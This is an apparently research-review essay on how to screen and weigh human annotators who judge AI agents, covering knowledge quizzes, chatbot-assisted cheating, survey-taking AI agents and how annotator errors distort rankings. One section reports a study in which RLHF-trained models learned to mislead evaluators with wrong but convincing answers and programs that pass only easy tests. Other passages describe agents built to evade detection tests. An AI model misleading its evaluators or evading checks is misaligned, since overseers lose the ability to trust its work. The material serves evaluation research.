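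A confusion matrix would not help the experts win, because the novices' mistake depends on what happens in the video, not on whether the better agent is on the left or the right. But if the researcher supplies known answers for five of the eight coal pairs, the experts match 17 answers and the novices 15. The experts' two votes then outweigh the novices' three, by 3.01 to 2.94, and the procedure corrects the remaining pairs. With only four known answers, all five annotators have equal weights and the novices still win. Known answers for pairs that don't test coal would not help, since everyone gets those pairs right.

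Weighting also needs enough judgements from each person to estimate their accuracy. BASALT's workers made about 47 on average. Even if the organisers had known the right answer to every one, the estimate for a worker who is right 80% of the time would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. Five judgements would be too few to give a useful estimate. Methods based on agreement also need several people to judge the same items. They would have been of little use for most of the dataset that Pisupati and colleagues built, where only one person labelled each trajectory.

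## Whether a short quiz can tell who knows the domain

Using a quiz score, whether as a pass mark or a weight, assumes that people who know the domain score higher than people who don't. Researchers can check this by giving the quiz to people whose knowledge they have already established another way, but neither Minecraft project reports doing so. The best evidence comes from researchers who survey programmers. They found questions that separate programmers from other people very well, but had to start again once chatbots could answer them.

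### Counting two kinds of mistake

To validate a Minecraft quiz, a researcher might find 100 people whose game accounts show hundreds of hours of play and 100 people who have never played, and test them all under the conditions that applicants will face. Some players will fail (false rejections), and some non-players will pass (false admissions). Raising the pass mark produces more false rejections and fewer false admissions, so the choice of pass mark depends on how much harm each error does.

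Suppose that a share $s$ of the applicants really play, and that the quiz rejects a fraction $R$ of players and admits a fraction $A$ of non-players. The expected cost per applicant is

$$s \, R \, c_R + (1 - s) \, A \, c_A$$

where $c_R$ is the cost of rejecting a player and $c_A$ is the cost of admitting a non-player. In the example below, replacing a rejected player costs \$10. An admitted non-player earns \$176, the BASALT average, for worthless judgements. The error counts are invented, and the costs assume 1,000 applicants and a researcher who hires everyone who passes.

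| Pass mark | Players rejected, out of 100 | Non-players admitted, out of 100 | Cost if 800 applicants play | Cost if 200 applicants play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 2 | 50 | $17,760 | $70,440 |
| 75% | 6 | 20 | $7,520 | $28,280 |
| 85% | 20 | 5 | $3,360 | $7,440 |
| 95% | 55 | 1 | $4,752 | $2,508 |

When 800 of the applicants play, the cheapest pass mark is 85%. When only 200 do, it is 95%, even though that turns away more than half of the players. With a pass mark of 65%, the panel is 89% players in the first case but only 33% in the second. The right pass mark for people who answered a call for expert players may therefore be wrong for an open listing on a crowd-work platform.

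Small validation groups leave a lot of doubt. If none of 20 non-players passes, the quiz could still admit as many as 14% of non-players. The groups also have to resemble the applicants. A quiz tested only on people with 500 hours of play and people with none might separate them easily but still admit most people who have played for a weekend. If a researcher uses one set of results to pick the best questions, some of those questions will have looked good by luck, so the final quiz needs a second test on new people.

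### Asking experts to set the pass mark

Examiners often set pass marks with a method that the psychometrician William Angoff described in 1971. Each expert on a panel imagines a candidate who is only just good enough and estimates the chance that this person would answer each question correctly. The panel adds up each expert's estimates and uses the average total as the pass mark. In many later versions, the experts discuss their estimates and look at real candidates' results before settling on a pass mark.

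For the BASALT question about mining by hand, an expert might give a barely adequate player a 95% chance of being right about the log, 90% for the plank and 80% for each of the two ores. That adds up to 3.45 points out of 4. If the panel members' totals for all 31 boxes averaged 26.4 points, the pass mark would be 85%.

This gives the researcher a reason for the pass mark, but the experts consider only people who are good enough. They would probably give such a person a 99% chance of knowing that zombies are dangerous. The question would add almost a full point to the pass mark, although most non-players would also get it right. An Angoff pass mark therefore still needs a trial on people who don't know the domain.

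None of the projects that published a pass mark reports using this method or gives any other reason for its figure. Milani and colleagues wanted to confirm basic knowledge of Minecraft, but they don't explain why a score of 65% shows it. *MCU* and *SafeTutors* don't explain their pass marks of 75% and 80% either.

### Questions that programmers find easy

Software researchers needed a validated quiz because recruitment services kept sending them the wrong people. In one survey from 2020, 96 of the 129 people supplied as programmers failed a programming test, according to Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2026), in *Weak Programmers Need Not Apply, LLMs Welcome!*

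Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, who ran that survey, set out to write better questions. *Designing and Evaluating Screening Questions for Online Surveys with Programmers* (2021) tested 16 questions on 249 people. Fifty were computer science students or professional programmers, and 100 had no programming skill. Another 52 came from Clickworker, a crowd-work platform, and said they could program. The remaining 47 were non-programmers who acted as cheats. The researchers offered them €2 for each task they solved and let them use any source.

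Two of the questions show a dozen lines of simplified code that print a phrase backwards. One asks for the name of the function's parameter, the label for the value the function receives. All the known programmers answered it correctly, compared with 13% of the non-programmers. The other asks what the code prints, which 94% of programmers and 7% of non-programmers answered correctly. If, within each group, getting one question right is unrelated to getting the other right, requiring both would admit 94% of programmers and about 1% of non-programmers.

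These questions work much better than asking whether players can eat bread in Minecraft, because people don't learn what a parameter is from everyday life. They also exposed many false claims, as 42% of the Clickworker recruits who said they could program did not meet the researchers' criteria.

The most reliable questions took the longest to answer, so the researchers added time limits in *Testing Time Limits in Screener Questions for Online Surveys with Programmers* (2022). They divided 74 computer science students into three groups. One had no limit, one was told to work as fast as possible, and one had a countdown. Several questions still worked well with a countdown. The researchers then gave timed questions to 24 non-programmers, who could not find the answers on Google before time ran out. The recommended limits ranged from 30 seconds for a definition to three minutes for working out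 what a piece of code does.

Serafini, Otto and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT-Resistant Screening Instrument for Identifying Non-Programmers*, tried 28 new questions on 51 programmers and 70 non-programmers. Most of the questions used pictures. For 7 or 15 seconds, the candidate saw a diagram, such as a drawing of a queue (a list in which the first item in is the first out). The question and answer options appeared only afterwards, usually for 12 seconds. Six of the picture questions worked especially well. Serafini and colleagues calculated how many people would pass a quiz of these six, using results from programmers working unaided and from non-programmers told to use ChatGPT.

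| Correct answers required | Programmers admitted | Non-programmers admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 6 | 99.55% | 4.17% |
| 5 of 6 | 94.83% | 0.53% |
| 6 of 6 | 67.24% | 0.03% |

Nobody has observed these rates. They come from a calculation that gives every programmer a 93.6% chance of getting each question right and every non-programmer about a 26% chance, but people in the same group differ. If one in ten non-programmers knew enough to get 80% of such questions right, and the others did worse so that the group average stayed at 26%, the share who got at least five of six right would rise from 0.53% to about 6.7%. The actual group may have been similarly mixed, because six of the 33 non-programmers using ChatGPT got more than half of the questions right. Serafini and colleagues suspect that some of these people could program.

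The programmers' rate may also be too high. Only 26 programmers worked unaided, and the researchers used the same programmers' answers to choose the best six questions. If programmers in general have an 85% chance of getting each question right, 78% of them would get at least five of the six right, rather than 95%.

Even so, the gap between the groups is large, and some questions that looked sensible proved useless in the trial. One was about what some code containing a complicated formula would print. Only 15% of the unaided programmers answered it correctly, compared with 32% of the unaided non-programmers. A panel of experts might well have approved that question. In general, questions about recognising a familiar picture separated the groups better than questions about reading code. For Minecraft, a few seconds of video showing a block that breaks without yielding anything might work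 better than a list of edible items.

### When most of the people rejected are genuine

Ryan and colleagues used the two questions about the backwards phrase in an unpaid survey of people who said they wrote code frequently. They also included two attention checks, such as an instruction to select "a little". They excluded from their analysis the 86 of 1,048 respondents who failed at least one of the four checks.

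They later had doubts, because some of the excluded people had written thoughtful answers about their work. Three researchers independently reread all 86 responses, then discussed the seven on which each had reached a different verdict. All three judged that 40 people should have stayed in, and a majority favoured keeping 74, or 86% of those excluded. The researchers had no independent record of who could program, so these figures are judgements rather than a count of errors. But the failure rates also suggest that some people were wrongly excluded, since 4.9% of respondents failed the harder question, compared with 6% of the known programmers in the 2021 study.

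The result makes sense because an unpaid survey about secure coding gives impostors little reason to apply. If ten of the 1,048 respondents were not programmers, the harder question would probably reject about nine of them along with 62 genuine programmers, so 87% of the people rejected would be genuine. In a paid survey where three-quarters of the applicants are impostors, only about 2% of the people the same question rejected would be genuine.

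The false rejections were also partly systematic. The questions used a style of code that people who work only in Python or with databases may never see, and some of those people failed. A Minecraft quiz could have a similar bias against people who play only in creative mode, where blocks are free and nobody needs to mine. They may not know the rule about coal but may be excellent judges of a village house, so excluding them would remove annotators that the house-building task needs.

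When Ryan and colleagues restored the 74 excluded people, their survey results hardly changed. Losing people this way matters more in a panel of 20 annotators.

### Looking the answers up

All of these error rates hold only if the candidate's answers show what the candidate knows. In a 2018 laboratory study, participants searched Google while researchers watched when a programming question was difficult. Candidates who take a quiz at home can look up answers unobserved, and they have a reason to, because passing may lead to hours of paid work.

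The guidelines in *Trust or Escalate* told annotators to look things up when they were unsure, so doing this is not always a fault. But a quiz question about mining coal gives candidates something to search for, which they won't have when they watch a video of an agent punching coal ore. Someone who looks up the rule for the quiz and then forgets it will see nothing odd in the video an hour later.

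Chatbots made looking things up much easier. In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West had 44 Mechanical Turk workers summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that between 33% and 46% of them had used a language model. Serafini and colleagues found that ChatGPT could answer all six of the timed programming questions recommended in 2022, even without seeing the answer options. They estimated that an average typist could cheat on a question about recursive functions in at most 26.4 of the 30 seconds allowed: 17.0 to copy the question, 4.4 for ChatGPT to reply, and up to 5 to choose an option.

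The picture questions were meant to close that gap, and they did for a while. On the six best questions, non-programmers averaged 17% correct unaided and 26% when told to use ChatGPT. Most gave up on ChatGPT after a few questions because they could not describe the picture or type out the code in time.

That was in 2023, when the usual version of ChatGPT could not read images. Naiakshina, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) write in *Robust Methods for Developer Screening in Rapidly Evolving AI Contexts* that ChatGPT can now get around still pictures. They tested video and audio questions that reveal the key information bit by bit, using 74 programmers and non-programmers. Programmers answered the audio questions accurately with little time pressure, while non-programmers with ChatGPT could not find the answers in time.

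The original text questions no longer offer much protection against cheating. In July 2025, Ryan and colleagues pasted the two questions from their survey into five free chatbots. All five named the parameter correctly, and three gave the right reversed phrase. The other two gave answers close enough, such as "muspi murel" instead of "muspi merol", that a cheat could have picked the right option from the list. That November, all five chatbots answered four more of the 2021 questions correctly. They all failed to work out the result of a short program, but free websites will run such a program for anyone who pastes it in.

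A Minecraft quiz is probably easier to cheat on than any of these, because public wikis explain the rules about ore and beds. A candidate who passes an untimed quiz at home either knows the game or spent a few minutes looking things up.

### AI agents that take surveys

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes a whole survey by itself, whereas a person with a chatbot still has to read the questions and tick the boxes. The agent receives an invented identity with an age, income and level of education, remembers its earlier answers, and imitates human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks.

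Westwood's agent named US state capitals correctly 95.5% of the time when its invented identity had a postgraduate degree, and 30.0% when that identity had not finished high school. Westwood had told it to imitate human limitations but had given it no instructions for particular questions. A similar agent could presumably play a keen Minecraft player who makes a couple of believable mistakes, so a researcher can't rely on perfect scores to detect it. Questions about video would not necessarily stop it, because it transcribes the sound and has a model describe a still image from every three seconds.

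Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that this finding is much narrower than Westwood's title suggests. Westwood showed that an agent can complete a survey once someone gives it the link. To earn money on a platform, an agent would also need an account with a believable history, and would have to get past checks on identity, devices and patterns of behaviour across many surveys. They also complain that Westwood has not released the code. One of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the matter, but the distinction between completing a survey and earning money on a platform is sound. Their objection left open how many agents were already doing the latter.

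*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most careful measurement so far. The researchers first validated their tests on known groups, as a quiz-writer should, by giving 12 tests for AI to 211 people in person and to several AI agents. Some tests were useless because more than 16% of the people failed them, and others because hardly any agents did. Five tests worked. The best one looked at typing, since agents tend to type unusually fast or evenly, or to paste. Another used instructions in transparent text, which an agent reads and a person can't see.

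Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests. Failure rates on the online platforms ranged from 6.0% on Prolific to 41.0% on Mechanical Turk, with Clickworker at 14.3%. Prolific's rate was not significantly different from the in-person rate. Some of the failures may come from people who pasted in text against the rules, rather than from agents. BASALT used Mechanical Turk in 2022, and the platform stopped taking new customers at the end of July 2026.

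Zhang and colleagues caution that their tests may miss people who fill in the survey themselves with help from a chatbot, so a low failure rate does not mean that people answer unaided. Such help seems to be common even on Prolific. In a pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. This does not prove that they used AI, but 45% is far higher than 6%. For a knowledge quiz, this kind of help is the bigger worry, because someone who seems honest and has a verified account can still ask a chatbot for the answers.

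Cheating on a quiz may also pay better than cheating on a survey. Zhang and colleagues asked an expert who knew all of their tests to build an agent that would evade them. The agent was never caught, but each survey cost \$6.23 to run and paid \$1, so nobody would do it for the money. A quiz that qualifies people for \$176 worth of judging, the BASALT average, would give them a stronger incentive to cheat, because the agent would have to pass the quiz only once.

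### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to ask people not to use AI, which can reduce its use, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Code that blocks copying and pasting is nearly as easy to add, although people can still use a second device. Both steps seem worth taking because neither turns away honest candidates.

Time limits turn some honest people away. In Serafini and colleagues' trial, most unaided programmers felt no pressure on the picture questions, but 19% felt very or extremely pressured on the code-reading questions. A server fault also delayed the pictures for the first seven programmers while the clock ran. Slow readers and people working in a second language are at a similar disadvantage throughout the quiz, though neither trait makes someone a worse judge of a video they can pause. Time limits therefore suit questions that a knowledgeable person can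 answer at a glance. How well they work also depends on the speed of current tools. The margin in the recursion example was less than four seconds, and the cheat spent almost two-thirds of the time typing, which a photograph of the screen would avoid.

Audio and video questions take longer to write and exclude some candidates, such as deaf people when the questions use audio. They may also become obsolete. Still pictures went from a recommended defence to an obsolete one in about two years, and the audio questions have been tested on only 74 people. Writing new questions for each project also helps because the only agent that beat all of Zhang and colleagues' tests had been built with full knowledge of them, while the six built without it always failed. However, readers can't inspect questions that are kept secret.

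Platform checks can establish that an account belongs to a real person, but not that this person has played Minecraft. They may not establish who is using the account either. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people buy and sell Mechanical Turk worker numbers. Someone who buys a qualified account also gets its quiz result. Typing checks are a useful addition, but they don't work on a tick-box quiz. In a project like BASALT, a researcher could apply them to the written justifications instead. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* advises recording only whether people type or paste, to protect their privacy.

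Ryan and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using screening questions to assess programmers' skill. They recommend either inviting only people already known to be programmers or not paying participants. In their strongest example, a health survey drew 73 responses in seven months without payment. After the researchers offered a \$5 gift card, 2,440 more arrived in three days, and all of those had to be discarded. But few people will judge 47 pairs of videos without pay, and finding volunteers for Ryan and colleagues' own survey took at least an hour a day for three months. Inviting people whose skill is already known is more practical for annotation. The *GROOT* team did something similar by using students from its own group, but the panel was small and had an interest in the result.

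The most reliable remedy is to interview candidates live. In one software study that Ryan and colleagues cite, researchers interviewed eight people who had passed the screening tests and had to disregard six of the interviews. Video calls are impractical for a ten-minute anonymous survey, but annotators do far more work than that. Ten-minute calls with each of BASALT's 65 workers would have taken about 11 hours, while the judging took 273. The researcher can play a clip of an agent punching coal ore and ask what is going wrong, leaving the candidate little time to consult a chatbot.

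## Whether domain knowledge changes the verdict

Even a quiz that measured knowledge perfectly would be useful only if people who pass and people who fail reached different verdicts on enough of the real comparisons. On some comparisons they surely agree. If one agent builds a house and the other walks into a lake, someone who has never played Minecraft can pick the winner. With the two coal videos, however, the verdict reverses once the annotator knows the rule about pickaxes.

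### The missing experiment on agents

No published study appears to have given the same trajectories to people who passed a knowledge quiz and to people who failed it. Projects that collect human verdicts on agents tend to hire only people who know the field. Three specialists in tool-calling agents labelled 100 trajectories for *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), and in-house experts labelled 140 for *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026). Both projects collected the labels to check automated evaluators, so they had little reason to pay novices as well. The closest comparison is between Peng and colleagues' two groups of annotators, but it is unclear whether those groups differed in knowledge.

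The experiment would be cheap. Suppose that people who know the game judge 90% of comparisons correctly and people who don't judge 80% correctly. By a standard calculation, about 200 judgements from each group would give a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. At the BASALT price of $3.75 each, 200 judgements from workers who had failed the quiz would have cost $750, about 5% of what the organisers spent. In practice more judgements would be needed, because several judgements by one worker, or of one video, are not independent evidence. Somebody would also have to establish the right answers. Choosing the videos well would reduce the number of judgements needed. If novices get 20% of the coal-like comparisons right and players get 80%, a dozen or so judgements from each group would be enough.

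People who pass a quiz may also be more careful than people who fail it, so a difference in their verdicts would not prove that knowledge caused it. A cleaner experiment would recruit only people who have never played, teach the rule about pickaxes to a randomly chosen half, and see whether the two halves pick different agents.

### Telling human players from AI

Researchers have studied gaming experience in a related task, in which people watch a game and decide whether a human or an AI is playing. Although this differs from judging whether an agent succeeded, the annotators still watch trajectories, and the researchers know the right answers.

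For *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) recruited 60 co-workers through internal mailing lists and showed them pairs of short videos of a character running to a target in a 3D combat game. The participants picked out the human player 84% of the time against one AI agent and 77% of the time against another. They also said how familiar they were with such games, but Devlin and colleagues report no analysis of those answers.

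*Navigates Like Me* (Milani, Juliani et al., 2023), a follow-up study, recruited 192 anonymous workers on Mechanical Turk, each of whom judged six pairs of videos. Against the same two types of agent, their median accuracy was 83%, so they did about as well as the colleagues who had judged in the earlier study, although the question and the videos were slightly different. Against a new agent, which the researchers had penalised in training for sudden turns and for running into walls, median accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing.

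Neither familiarity with action games in general nor familiarity with this particular game significantly predicted accuracy in any of the three groups. Milani and colleagues conclude that there is no relationship, but their figures don't rule one out. Accuracy rose with general familiarity in all three groups, by 3, 6 and 4 percentage points per step on the familiarity scale. In the earlier survey, that scale had four steps, from never having heard of such games to playing them regularly. If the follow-up scored its answers the same way, regular players would have been 9 to 18 points more accurate than people who had never heard of the games. The groups had only 50, 50 and 92 members, too few to detect an effect of that size reliably. Combining the three results by a standard method (Stouffer's) gives a pattern that would arise only about 4% of the time if general familiarity made no difference.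 This is weak evidence, because it singles out one of two measures after the fact. The other measure, familiarity with this particular game, was associated with slightly lower accuracy.

Milani and colleagues sensibly suggest that familiarity with the game has a small effect because everyone has watched people walk and run. They expect it to matter more when judges watch the full game, including its fighting and objectives.

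The judges may not all have been answering the same question. The survey asked which video showed navigation more like a human's in the real world. In a sample of 53 written justifications, 11 were clearly about how people control a video game character, 2 were clearly about real-world movement, and the other 40 could have been about either. One judge rejected a character because it jumped from a height that would injure a real person, while another accepted one because it bumped into a wall, as players do when they look away from the screen. A quiz about the game would not have shown which judges had understood the task.

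Knowing how AI behaves may be more useful here than knowing the game. Accurate judges tended to describe smooth movement as human, while inaccurate ones more often took it as a sign of a machine. Milani and colleagues suggest that the inaccurate judges overestimated what AI could do. However, the difference in reasons may come partly from which videos people watched. Judges counted as accurate if they got at least five of six answers right, and the published quartiles imply that at least three-quarters of those who watched the new, smoother agent scored lower, compared with at most half of those who watched the older one. Still, the researchers found that people gave similar reasons for both agents overall.

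Better evidence comes from text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found that frequent chatbot users, who had experience of the kind of text they were judging, were far better at spotting machine-written articles than people who rarely used chatbots. A majority vote of five frequent users misclassified only one of 300 articles.

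Expert players have also made mistakes that a novice could not have made. Hingston (2009), in *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots*, describes the first BotPrize contest, in which five judges each played ten-minute matches of the shooting game Unreal Tournament 2004 against one human and one AI opponent. Four judges were keen players. One of them, an expert, used a special move to become invisible, saw an opponent keep following, and wrongly concluded that this human player had to be a bot. The contest's modified version of the game had probably kept displaying the invisible player's name. The fifth judge, an AI researcher who played badly, correctly identified an opponent as a bot after beating it, reasoning that any human would have won.

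As a group, the judges rated each of the five humans as more human than any of the five bots. Hingston also weighted the ratings by each judge's accuracy and got almost the same order. But four years later, in 2012, judges took the two winning bots for human 52% of the time and the real humans only 40% of the time, according to PC Gamer's *Unreal Tournament 2004 custom bots pass a deathmatch Turing test*.

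Years of play do not guarantee good judgement either. In *Identification of Play Styles in Universal Fighting Engine* (2021), three people who had played fighting games at least weekly for more than three years tried to say whether each of ten players was human. They got eight, six and two right, a total of 16 out of 30, where random guessing would average 15. They also had different ideas of what human play looks like.

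*Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026), a study of AI chess play, tested candidate annotators instead of relying on players' ratings. Candidates watched 20 segments of recorded games and had to say which side, if either, was a bot. The pass mark was 70%, and 12 of 14 candidates reached it, with a median score of 75%. The idea is sound, but the test may have a flaw. As the paper describes the test, the answer "neither" was available on the ten segments that had no bot. If it appeared only on those, its presence revealed the answer. A candidate who noticed could get all ten right, guess on the other ten, and average 75% without being able to tell a bot from a person.

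### Outcomes that anyone can see

Annotators can reach some verdicts with little more than the right evidence. *MM-ToolSandBox* gave its annotators the criteria for each task and a list of every change the agent had made to the database. Annotators with that list can check whether the agent made a booking, rather than infer it from the agent's messages.

*LPS-Bench* (2026) tests whether computer-use agents notice safety risks in long tasks. Two annotators, working separately with a written safety criterion for each case, agreed on 210 of 216 trajectories (97%). Agreement is harder to reach when the verdict depends on how people interpret a limit. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the bounds of an assignment under pressure to reach the goal. Five experts labelled 100 trajectories in its calibration data and were unanimous on 68.

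The two figures are closer than they look, because five people have more chances to disagree than two. Two experts picked at random would agree 87% of the time if every split in *ScopeBench* was four to one, and 81% if every split was three to two. The experts disagreed more often about trajectories that the majority cleared. They were unanimous on only 11 of those 26, compared with 57 of the 74 in which the majority found a violation. An annotator needs only one clear breach to decide that an agent broke the rules, but has to be satisfied with every step to clear it.

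*Cheap and Fast—But Is It Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) provides the classic evidence that novices can replace experts. Mechanical Turk workers redid five language tasks that experts had already labelled: rating how strongly headlines expressed emotions such as anger and joy, rating how similar two words were, deciding whether one sentence followed from another, putting events in order, and choosing the right sense of a word. The workers' pooled answers agreed well with the experts'. On the headlines, matching the quality of one expert took four workers on average. On the word-sense task, the pooled answers disagreed with the experts' label only once, and the experts' label turned out to be wrong.

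Pooling worked so well because most of the workers' errors were individual slips. The tasks mainly required fluent English, so the "non-experts" already had the relevant knowledge. Pooling also worked for the running characters in Devlin and colleagues' study. Individual judges were wrong about a fifth of the time, but the majority was right about all 12 pairs that compared a human with an agent. Pooling would not help with the coal videos, because novices share a misconception.

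Snow and colleagues' result therefore applies to much of the work of judging agents, such as deciding whether a waterfall is flowing or the animals are in the pen. For verdicts like these, paying for a third and fourth annotator would probably help more than paying for a quiz.

### Errors that a careful novice would miss

Some of the strongest evidence that expertise matters comes from machine translation. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark every error in translations from the previous year's WMT, an annual competition for translation systems. The translators could see the whole document. The resulting ranking differed substantially from the one crowd workers had produced, and it placed human translations clearly above machine ones.

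Marking errors is a different task from giving an overall score, so the method might have caused the change. But Freitag and colleagues also had professionals and crowd workers score translations on the same simple scale, and the crowd workers still underrated the human translations. A fluent mistranslation looks fine to someone who doesn't check it closely against the source. Some automatic metrics agreed with the professionals better than the crowd workers did.

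Later work reduced the expertise annotators needed but did not eliminate it. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) had annotators highlight the faulty parts of a translation, mark each as minor or major, and then give a score. This was about as good as full error classification, faster and cheaper, and didn't require specialists in the classification scheme. WMT adopted the method in 2024 but still hired professional annotators to apply it.

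Summaries are similarly hard to judge because they can read well and still leave out what matters. In *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems Is Risky*, Gillick and Liu (2010) repeated an official evaluation with Mechanical Turk workers, who could not reproduce the experts' ranking of the systems.

However, expertise doesn't guarantee a correct verdict when the output looks convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to win approval, using reinforcement learning with rewards that stood in for human judgement. People judged the models' answers before and after this training. For questions about long passages, the 35 evaluators were native English speakers with experience of such work, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and they had three minutes per question. For programming tasks, the ten evaluators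 were students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew Python well. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases.

The reading models were trained on one of two rewards, one modeled on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages and the other on users' general preferences between chatbots. For programming, the reward depended only on whether the program passed the two easiest tests.

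| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after | Evaluators who became less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 71% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 76% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% | 90% |

The models' answers became barely more correct, but people approved of them 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, evaluators choosing between two answers ended up doing worse than chance. The programmers spent slightly longer on each program after the model's training and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness does not explain their errors. But the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and tended to pass the few simple tests that a person writes. In one example, the trained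 model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the official ones.

Wen and colleagues also report that the programmers' verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with whether a program was correct, 0.59 with whether it passed the two easiest tests, and 0.63 with other programmers' verdicts. The programmers agreed with one another more than their verdicts matched the programs' actual correctness because they shared a shortcut.

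Knowledge may still help, since the study included no novices, and Wen and colleagues name the lack of evaluators of varying ability as a limitation. But a quiz on Python would not have prevented the errors, because all ten students would presumably have passed. Time may have mattered more. Panels of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers for the reading task, so people could answer the questions given enough time. A researcher with a fixed budget might get more from doubling the time per trajectory than from screening annotators, although this experiment did not compare the two.

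In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how the models came to be misleading. They examined the code and found that in the reading task, the model usually saw only the start of the story. In about 86% to 88% of cases, that part did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model that assigned rewards did not see the story at all. Training under these conditions can teach a model only to sound right. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the prompts and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged the dense programs that evaluators found hard to read.

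Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the reading task with the general-preference reward, using a newer model and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had barely improved in the original experiment. With the newer model and the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full story. The original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, but they don't mention this in their paper.

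The criticism is strong enough that the study should not count as evidence of what ordinary training does to a model. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, and their objections barely apply to it. Whatever made the programs misleading, experienced programmers still accepted almost half of the wrong ones. That result matters more for screening, because agents can also produce work that looks right but is wrong.

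### Questions of taste

Many of the questions people ask about AI output don't depend on facts that an annotator might not know. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. To check the votes, the researchers had experts judge a sample of the same answers, looking up facts as they went. The experts agreed with the users 72% to 83% of the time, only slightly less often than they agreed with each other (79% to 90%).

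The sample makes the users look good because it compared one of the strongest models of the time with two weaker ones. Closer contests would probably have produced more disagreement of every kind. Wen and colleagues also point out that such votes often come from untrained people who spend about a minute on each, which leaves little time to notice an error.

How raters see the material can matter as much as who they are. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, had crowd workers and English teachers rate short stories. The teachers rated stories by people above stories by a model, but the crowd workers, who had met strict entry requirements, did not. The crowd workers' ratings improved when they saw a human story and a model's story together. BASALT's side-by-side videos may have made up for some missing expertise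 in the same way.

But comparisons can also depend on what else people have watched. In Devlin and colleagues' study, both groups judged which of the same two agents looked more human. Neither answer was wrong, since both agents were AI. One agent got 78% of the choices in the group that had also seen it alongside human players, but only 62% in the group that had seen its rival alongside them. The researchers had matched the videos and suspect that the other clips affected people's judgement.

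Experts also disagree about taste, sometimes more than novices do. For *SummEval* (2021), Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues had five crowd workers and three experts rate each of 1,600 summaries of news articles for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the crowd workers scored 0.49 and the experts 0.41. The experts then reviewed the ratings on which they differed, and their agreement rose to 0.71, so a researcher who compared only the initial scores might have wrongly dismissed the experts.

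The second round made the experts compare their standards without teaching them anything about news or grammar. Similarly, two Minecraft players with perfect quiz scores can disagree about whether a desert house with a birch roof suits its village, and a harder quiz would not reduce their disagreement.

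## What annotators' errors do to rankings and to automated evaluators

Even carefully chosen annotators will get some verdicts wrong. These errors may cancel out when a ranking pools thousands of verdicts, or they may put the wrong agent on top, depending mainly on whether the errors favour some agents over others.

### Errors that blur a ranking and errors that reorder it

Suppose agent A really does better than agent B in a share $w$ of their comparisons, and annotators pick the wrong agent at random with probability $e$. A then wins a share

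$$w(1-e) + (1-w)e = \tfrac12 + (1-2e)\left(w - \tfrac12\right)$$

If agent A should win 60% of comparisons and annotators err 20% of the time, A wins 56%. The lead shrinks but does not reverse, and the researcher can make up for the errors by collecting about 2.8 times as many comparisons. *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026) similarly notes that, with its own method, errors that average out to zero leave the results valid but less precise.

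Random errors can still swap the ranks of agents that are nearly tied. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) simulated careless voters by replacing 10% of votes with random ones, and two of the three chatbots it examined moved five places on the leaderboard. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing 0.003% of the votes can change the top of a chatbot ranking. That is a worst case, because the method selects the most influential votes, and chance would rarely remove exactly those.

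Other rankings are more stable. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), computer science students marked the step where an agent's attempt went wrong, and researchers compared automated methods for finding that step. When the researchers resampled the existing human labels on 294 trajectories 10,000 times, the same method came first every time. But the resampling could use only answers that annotators had given, so it could not reveal a mistake that all of them made.

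Mistakes that annotators share can reverse a ranking. Suppose two agents each try to collect coal 100 times. The first wanders about when it fails, and annotators seldom mistake this for success. The second fails by punching one block of ore after another, which annotators who don't know the rule about pickaxes often count as success.

| | Wandering agent | Punching agent |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 40 |
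| Failures that annotators pass | 5 of 50 | 24 of 60 |
| Apparent successes | 55 | 64 |

The worse agent now leads by nine points. If annotators had passed 40% of both agents' failures, the totals would have been 70 for the better agent and 64 for the worse one. When annotators are equally lenient with all agents, the gaps narrow but the order stays the same.

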